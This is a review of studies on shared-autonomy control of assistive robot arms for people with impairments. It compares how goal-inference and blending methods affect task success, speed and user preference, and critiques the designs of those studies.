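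Intended users seem to learn at least some kinds of help quickly. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with upper-limb impairments carried out an everyday task with software that adapted which movements their input device controlled. They succeeded in most of the 81 trials, and everyone managed the task within a short time. The study compared three input devices rather than different kinds of help, and relied mainly on what participants reported. It does not show that people come to prefer such a system.

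*One Body, Two Minds* (2026) describes a design that allows much longer practice. After a study in which people wearing a robotic hand made three attempts each, four users continued practising until they stopped improving or felt they had reached their best. Their earlier experience ranged from half an hour to more than 30 hours. They practised in the style of a "speedrun", racing against their own best times. This measures how fast people can become, but not which kind of help they would choose for everyday tasks such as eating dinner.

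Studies in people's homes would be more useful, but there are not many. Few robot manipulators have gone into homes for repeated use, according to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), although many people have adopted wheelchair-mounted arms such as the Jaco. The paper reports a home deployment in which the user controlled a mobile robot with signals from partly paralysed muscles. It mainly evaluates that interface over time and across many daily tasks, rather than comparing ways of helping when the user's goal is unknown.

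Software can also adapt to the user. *SARI* (2022) presents a robot that learns to help over repeated interactions. Two of its three user studies had non-disabled participants, and the third was a pilot with one disabled adult who regularly operates assistive arms.

### Differences between people

Gopinath and colleagues offer a plausible reason why injured and uninjured people want different amounts of help. The two groups switched modes about equally often, but the injured participants took longer to make the same number of switches, so help that removes a switch saves them more time. The injured participants became faster after asking for more help in the second round.

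With direct teleoperation, the injured participants were significantly slower than the others (p = 0.0005). When people used the settings they had chosen for themselves, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.096). Gopinath and his co-authors call the groups statistically equivalent, but a nonsignificant difference with only four injured participants doesn't show that. The groups also differed in age and sex, so injury may not explain all of their choices.

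Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied ten people with mobility impairments, most of them paralysed by spinal cord injuries. A robot arm fed them pieces of fruit. Control here meant making decisions about the meal, not steering the arm with a joystick. In every mode they chose the fruit. In the least automated mode, they also chose how the robot speared it, how it brought the fork to their mouth and when. Three other modes each automated one of these decisions. In some trials, the researchers deliberately made the robot fail and then recover after one attempt, to see how much errors put people off.

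After each trial, participants rated their control over the meal, the effort compared with full automation, and whether they would use such a robot daily. These ratings did not differ significantly between modes, nor did those of eight more people with impairments who watched videos of the same modes. Participants tended to prefer the least automated mode to the partly automated ones, and Collier and colleagues cite the study for that tendency, but ten people are too few to settle whether it is real. Automating a single decision did not seem to save much effort, so participants had little reason to give up that decision.

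The six participants with more severe impairments gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy than the four with milder ones (p < 0.03). This difference did not depend significantly on the mode, so it does not show that people with more severe impairments want more automation. They rated the robot higher in general, including on usefulness. Bhattacharjee and his co-authors suggest that people with milder impairments expected more from it.

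One participant already owned a Kinova arm with no automatic help. He estimated that steering it to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The trials in this study took 1.5 minutes on average. Few people would insist on steering when it takes that much longer, whereas in the grasping study the difference was only a few seconds. People may not even notice small delays. In one of the deliberate errors, the robot waited five seconds before approaching the person's open mouth, and none of the participants noticed.

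A person's preferences may also change with the occasion. Bhattacharjee's participants preferred to command the robot by voice when eating alone and through a screen when eating with others. They tended to like a faster robot when alone, while some felt safer with a slower one in company, though the differences in speed ratings were not significant.

These results agree with the remark in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), a pilot study of 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without, that no single way of sharing control suits everyone. They also suggest that asking how much control a person wants is too crude. One of Bhattacharjee's participants, who is paralysed from the neck down, wanted to give a single command and leave every other decision to the robot, but said "what I do want to control is the speed".

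## Comparisons by other groups, from planned to learned assistance

The researchers who designed the POMDP-based controller also ran the grasping and feeding experiments. To repeat the comparison, another group would have people do the same task with hindsight optimization and with predict-then-blend control, keep the goal inference identical, and ask which method they preferred. The closest later studies either omit hindsight optimization or change several things at once.

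Zurek and colleagues used blending and no assistance as their baselines. Oh and colleagues discuss hindsight optimization as the alternative to blending, but their participants tried only blending and direct control. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight optimization only to supply robot motion for its own method to blend in, and did not include it among the five methods participants tried.

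These groups were also testing their own methods. Researchers know how to tune a controller they built but often have to guess at good settings for someone else's, so a large advantage for their own method is weaker evidence than the same result from a neutral group.

### Averaging over the goals, with eye tracking

At Amazon, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) tested the design most like the feeding study's in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*. Twenty people used a game controller to pick three items from a storage bin in a set order while watching the robot arm on a screen. The software updated its belief over six possible goals using the user's steering and data from an eye tracker on the monitor.

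It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, scaled to run from 0 (one certain goal) to 1 (all *n* goals equally likely):

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_g b(g)\log b(g)$$

It then looks for hand positions *p* that keep this cost low:

$$H\,|p-p_u|^2 + (1-H)\sum_g b(g)\,|p-g|^2$$

Here *p_u* is the position the user has commanded. Genua and colleagues give both parts the same constant factor. If we ignore speed limits and obstacles, the lowest cost is therefore at

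$$p = H\,p_u + (1-H)\sum_g b(g)\,g$$

This is blending with an arbitration weight of 1 − *H*, except that the robot aims at the average of all the goals instead of the most likely one. For six items, the weights are as follows.

| Belief | Robot's share | Where the robot pulls |
|---|---|---|
| All six equally likely | 0 | nowhere |
| Three equally likely, the others ruled out | 0.39 | the average position of the three |
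| Two equally likely, the others ruled out | 0.61 | halfway between the two |
| 80% on one, 4% on each of the others | 0.54 | mostly towards the one |
| 95% on one, 1% on each of the others | 0.84 | almost exactly towards the one |

This controller hedges between goals differently from the 2015 one. It gives no help while every goal is equally likely, whereas the POMDP-based controller would already be moving the hand towards all of them. When two items are tied for most likely, this controller takes more than half of the control and pulls towards the space between them. Javdani and colleagues had avoided squared distance to prevent that pull.

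One baseline spread its assistance over several targets, weighted by distance. The other shifted control between the person and the robot based on distance from a preset goal. Compared with these, the new method cut the time to retrieve an item by at least 61%, the length of the hand's path by 44% and the user's input by 60%. Participants also reported a strong sense of control and low workload. The time saving is about as large as that of POMDP-based assistance in the feeding study.

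Not all of this can be credited to averaging over goals. The new method also had the eye tracker, which probably let it find the goal early, because people who know which item they must fetch next usually look at it. The new method also helped from further away. One of the baselines spread its help over several targets too, so the study did not cleanly compare hedging with guessing. A version of the same controller that used the same gaze data but aimed only at the most likely item would have separated these effects.

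### Learning how much to help

In 2019 Oh and colleagues proposed learning the arbitration weight from people's use of the system. They argued that a fixed rule can easily be too timid or too aggressive. In their simulated gripper task, the user sets the speed and the software changes only the direction, so the weight is how far the software turns the motion from the user's direction toward the robot's, as a fraction of the angle between them.

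After each attempt, the object the person wanted is known, so the software can calculate which direction would have been best at every moment. Suppose the user steered 10° to the left of the best direction, while the robot guessed the wrong object and headed 50° to the right of it. The two commands were 60° apart, and the user's command needed a 10° correction, so the best weight on the robot's command was 10/60, or about 0.17. If the robot had guessed correctly, the best weight would have been 1. A neural network learns to predict these weights from the state of the scene, the scores for each object and the user's command. This method uses real hindsight, whereas hindsight optimization only assumes that the goal will soon be known.

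People steer differently once the software helps, so training on unassisted steering alone would not work well. Oh and colleagues therefore collected 30 attempts with the current network, added them to the data, retrained, and repeated this until they had 120 attempts. Five people then used each of the four successive versions ten times. Performance improved with each version and ended up similar to that of a hand-written blending rule. The experiment had only five participants and measured only completion time, so it shows that software can learn a reasonable weight, but not that people would prefer it.

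*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) reports a similar result. It compared assistance learned from a person's earlier attempts with an established method that was given a list of possible goals in advance. When the users' goals were on the list, their effort did not differ significantly between the two methods. Learning seems to help mainly when the list is wrong or missing.

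Farhadi and colleagues trained the blending weight together with the goal inference. Their network, BRACE, sets the robot's share of the motion using information about nearby obstacles and the probabilities of all the goals, rather than only the most likely goal. Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to one of several targets.

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
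| No help | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Learned help with no explicit goals (DQN) | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| Help only when the software judges its action better (IDA) | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| User sets the robot's share | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

BRACE also had the best ratings overall, though a few participants preferred no help. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to its display, which highlighted the inferred goal and showed how much help the software was giving. Most people in Belsare and colleagues' study also chose interfaces that showed what the robot had inferred, so many participants could have liked BRACE for its display alone.

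The robot's share under BRACE started at about 0.28 and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear. Farhadi and colleagues offer a proof that the best amount of help always falls as uncertainty about the goal grows. This appears to contradict the case for POMDP-based assistance, but the proof assumes that help becomes more valuable as the belief settles on one goal. That assumption is reasonable for targets scattered around a screen. For three bites on one plate, though, help with bringing the fork over and tipping it down is worth about as much before the software has identified the bite as afterwards. A second theorem in the same paper fits this case better. It implies that using the whole belief to set the amount of help brings no advantage when every goal calls for the same amount.

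### When the robot's skill is the uncertain part

Planned assistance needs a list of goals and a way to compute the motion towards each. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists hindsight optimization among the methods with this limitation, along with a 2023 POMDP method by Yow, Garg and Ang for grasping when the user's intent is uncertain. Several groups in 2026 have instead used vision-language-action models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of robot recordings to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The instruction can name the task, so the software may not need to infer it, but the network often fails to carry it out.

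*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blended a network of this kind with a person's steering. The network has full control whenever the joystick is still. When the person steers, one of three rules applies. Takeover gives the person full control, equal blending gives each side half, and the agreement rule sets the robot's share by the angle between the two commands. That share is close to 1 when the commands point the same way, 0.95 at 60°, 0.5 at 90°, 0.05 at 120° and close to 0 when they are opposed.

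Fourteen people tried all three rules and direct teleoperation without knowing which was active. The simulated tasks included putting cups on plates. The tasks with a real arm, which participants watched through a webcam, included stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Thirteen people completed the real-arm part. The times below cover successful attempts only.

| | Robot alone | Direct teleoperation | Equal blending | Agreement rule | Takeover |
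|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Time, real arm | 44.8 s | 42.4 s | 34.4 s | 36.1 s | 37.8 s |
| Share of time spent steering, real arm | 0% | 100% | 45% | 43% | 44% |
| Workload (0 to 100), real arm | – | 53.8 | 38.5 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| First choices, real arm | – | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

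In simulation, the agreement rule received 7 of 14 first choices and takeover received 6. Equal blending produced no more successes than direct teleoperation and had a slightly higher workload. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a task in which the person had to push steadily against the network's motion, because little of that push remains when control is always split equally. The agreement rule and takeover both yield to the person when the person disagrees with the network.

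One experienced user of assistive arms, a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, ranked direct teleoperation first both in simulation and on the real arm. On the real arm, he finished 15.5% faster with assistance and succeeded equally often, but he rated the workload at 27.5 without assistance and between 36.7 and 44.2 with it. He had no training with the assistance, and he was already very good at steering, so it could save him less work.

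The user study has no condition in which the software infers a goal, so it does not test hedging. But it shows that people welcome help that yields to them when the task is hard enough that they fail two-thirds of the time unaided.

Du, Bowman and Zhang's study shows what happens when blending ignores the robot's weakness. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, had one model infer which of five tasks the person was doing and a small vision-language-action model carry it out. They estimated the second model's competence by sampling several possible motions from it and checking how far they spread and how jagged they were. Then they set the robot's share to

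$$w = \sigma\big(5(\alpha\beta - 0.4) - \delta\big)$$

where *σ* is the S-shaped logistic function, *α* is confidence in the task, *β* is confidence in the robot's competence, and *δ* is disagreement between the two commands, from 0 to 1. If the software is 90% sure of the task but its competence score is only 0.3, the robot's share is 0.34. Without *β* in the formula it would be 0.92, and even a person pushing in exactly the opposite direction would bring it down only to 0.82.

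Twelve people moved and stacked cubes and LEGO pieces, with 48 attempts per method. They succeeded in 44% of attempts with the rule that used only confidence in the task, which is the usual form of predict-then-blend control. They succeeded in 83% with no help, 92% with the rule that included competence, and 10% when the robot always had half of the control. The gap between 83% and 92% is only four attempts, and participants always used manual control first, so practice favoured the assisted methods. Participants still rated manual control slightly higher than the best assisted method (3.96 against 3.66 out of 5), but the difference was not significant.

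The drop from 83% to 44% is too large for the order of the conditions to explain, and practice would have had the opposite effect. Dragan and Srinivasa said in 2013 that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself as well as in its prediction. The early experiments could ignore this because a planned path to a cup on a table rarely fails.

### Blending with everything the robot might do

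A vision-language-action model can produce many different motions for the same scene. It may be equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Trautman's objection to blending, that the average of two good motions can be a bad one, therefore applies here too. Song and colleagues tested a remedy that treats the user's command as a noisy measurement of the intended motion and combines it with the model's whole distribution of motions by Bayes' rule.

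Suppose the model is equally likely to choose a motion about 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, with a spread of 2 cm around each, and the user steers 4 cm to the right with an uncertainty of 4 cm. Bayes' rule gives the rightward option a probability of 98% and centres it at 8.8 cm to the right. With linear blending, if the model produced the leftward motion, an equal blend moves the hand 3 cm to the left.

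Participants opened a drawer and put a grape in it using the Bayesian combination, linear blending with the same model, and direct teleoperation. The Bayesian combination gave significantly shorter paths than both alternatives. It was also significantly faster than direct teleoperation, but Song and colleagues report no significant time advantage over linear blending. The instruction named the task in advance, so the uncertainty was over ways of moving, not over goals. Because both assisted methods used the same model, the comparison isolates the effect of how commands are combined better than most.

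Their larger experiment tested the complete system, Assistron, on 17 novices. The novices had to make a table match a photograph by opening a drawer, putting away a plastic grape and an avocado, and standing a pen and a tube of toothpaste in cups. They gave spoken instructions, and the robot made the long movements by itself. When a small detector found that the gripper was about to grasp or release something, Assistron prompted the user to steer.

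| | Robot following speech alone | Direct joystick control | Assistron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-tasks completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Average time | reached the 7-minute limit | 305.9 s | 324.5 s |

With Assistron, people steered or spoke for only 56.5% of the time. They rated it as significantly quicker than the joystick, although it took almost 19 seconds longer on average. They also found it easier to use and significantly less demanding, mentally and physically, but they trusted it less and gave it a lower score for doing what they wanted. In the 2015 grasping study, participants knew that the POMDP-based help was faster and still tended not to prefer it. Assistron saved no time, yet people were more willing to use it again than the joystick.

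The researchers also report that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with assistance (a correlation of 0.76). This correlation has the same flaw as the plot of time savings in the grasping study, because each person's joystick time is part of the calculated saving.

### A list of goals that changes

Outside the laboratory, nobody can list everything a person might want to do in a kitchen, so *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets its list of possible goals change as the person works. It uses a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses, called particles. Here each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven" or "pick up the sponge".

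A language model takes a description of the scene and the goals already completed or rejected, and proposes what the person might do next. The software draws proposals until 5% or less of them have occurred only once, which it uses as a sign that few new ones are turning up. For example, if 20 of 40 proposals are for opening the oven, 10 for picking up the sponge and 8 for moving the plate, and the remaining two are different ideas that came up once each, the share is 2/40, or 5%. The software then stops, drops the two single ideas and starts with weights of 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21 for the other three.

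The user's steering then changes the weights. For each goal, the software works out how the robot would move, and multiplies the goal's weight by

$$\exp\big(k\,(\cos\theta + 1)\big)$$

where *θ* is the angle between the user's command and that motion, and *k* sets how fast the weights change. If *k* is 1 and the user steers straight towards the sponge, at right angles to the motions for the other two goals, the sponge's weight goes from 0.26 to 0.49. After two more such inputs it is 0.88. If the command points away from the motions for every goal, the software offers no help, and the language model takes the rejection into account in its next proposals.

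The method tracks several possible goals but assists towards only one at a time. The robot contributes only when one goal's weight passes 0.8, and it then moves towards that goal with an arbitration weight of 0.1. In the terms of the older studies, this is predict-then-blend control with a changing list of goals and very little robot input. Fu and colleagues chose the low arbitration weight so that the person could always override the robot.

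Twelve people, half of whom had experience with robots, steered an arm with a joystick in three tabletop scenes. They compared the particle filter with direct teleoperation, SAPS, and CASPER, a system Liu and colleagues presented in 2025. CASPER uses a vision-language model to infer the task from the person's steering and, after confirmation, carries out the whole task by itself. With SAPS, participants said their goal aloud, an advantage the particle filter did not have.

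In the two scenes for which the robot already had suitable skills, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS and CASPER. It was about as successful and as fast as direct teleoperation, but people spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle filter, and the other preferred direct teleoperation. Eight ranked SAPS last. Participants complained that SAPS often resisted their inputs and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses. Overriding these guesses until the robot found the right task also took time.

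In the third scene, the robot had no prepared skills. The particle filter recorded how people did each task and had a language model write a skill from the recording. By the third attempt, everyone succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Participants repeated this scene only with the particle filter, so their own practice may account for part of the improvement.

SAPS thus did well in its designers' study, but most people in a competitor's study ranked it last. One reason may be how well participants did without assistance. Zhou and colleagues' participants watched through a webcam and succeeded in only about a third of their unaided attempts with the real arm, so assistance could help them a lot. Fu and colleagues' participants sat next to the table and did as well alone as with the best assistance, so they gained little to make up for a robot that pulled against them. The groups also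 trained the underlying model on different examples, and each had an interest in its own method. The complaint about resistance fits equal blending and, for sideways pushes, the agreement rule. Under takeover, the robot yields at once but starts moving again as soon as the person lets go of the joystick.

The 11-to-1 preference is too lopsided to be chance, but it cannot be credited to any single part of the method because the particle filter differed from SAPS in how it chose the goal, how it moved and how hard it pushed. The particle filter's light push may well have mattered most to people who disliked resistance, and it would have been useful to test SAPS with a weight of 0.1.

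### Users who change their minds

The 2015 controller assumes that a person wants the same object throughout an attempt, so evidence for a new goal must first cancel the earlier evidence. After ten inputs that each favour a cup over a bowl by four to one, it takes ten equally strong inputs favouring the bowl to make the two equally likely again. Du and colleagues instead assume a 10% chance at every update that the person has switched to one of the other four tasks. About three of the same four-to-one inputs are then enough to make the new task the more likely one.

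In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had participants change goals during a trial. Twelve people, nine with a background in robotics, grasped pieces of stationery with a real robot arm. They controlled it with either a game controller or a haptic device, a handle that can push back against the hand. In some trials they kept to one object, in others they switched once, and in the hardest they switched to a second object and back. A sound signalled each switch at a moment they could not predict.

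The robot's command was the average of its motions towards all the objects, weighted by its belief in each, much as in POMDP-based assistance. But the robot's share of the control grew with its confidence, which Chen and colleagues define as the gap between the two highest probabilities. With beliefs of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, confidence is only 0.05, so the person gets little help even if the two most likely objects lie in the same direction.

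The new method adds a force that depends on the direction of steering. When confidence is low, the arm feels sluggish if the user steers away from where the robot would go. With the published settings, at half the confidence threshold, the added damping is 10 newton-seconds per metre in the robot's preferred direction, 20 at right angles to it and 30 in the opposite direction. Above the threshold, the force becomes a spring-like pull. A similar force steers the arm away from positions where its joints lose freedom of movement.

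Standard blending shortened the task compared with direct teleoperation, and the added force shortened it significantly further. Blending did not bring the user's and the robot's commands closer together, and in the trials with two switches the commands disagreed more than under direct teleoperation. The added force reduced the disagreement. Ten people preferred blending with the force, one preferred blending alone and one preferred no help.

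This is the best-controlled comparison among the 2026 studies, because the two assisted methods used the same goal inference, robot motions and blending and differed only in the force. Both averaged over all the goals, however, so the result does not show whether people like hedging. Chen and colleagues interpret the improvement as better communication of the robot's intent, but the spring-like force also pushes the hand towards the goal, so some of the gain may come from more help. A sound announced every switch, so participants always knew which object they wanted next. Someone who was undecided might prefer an arm that held back until they had chosen.
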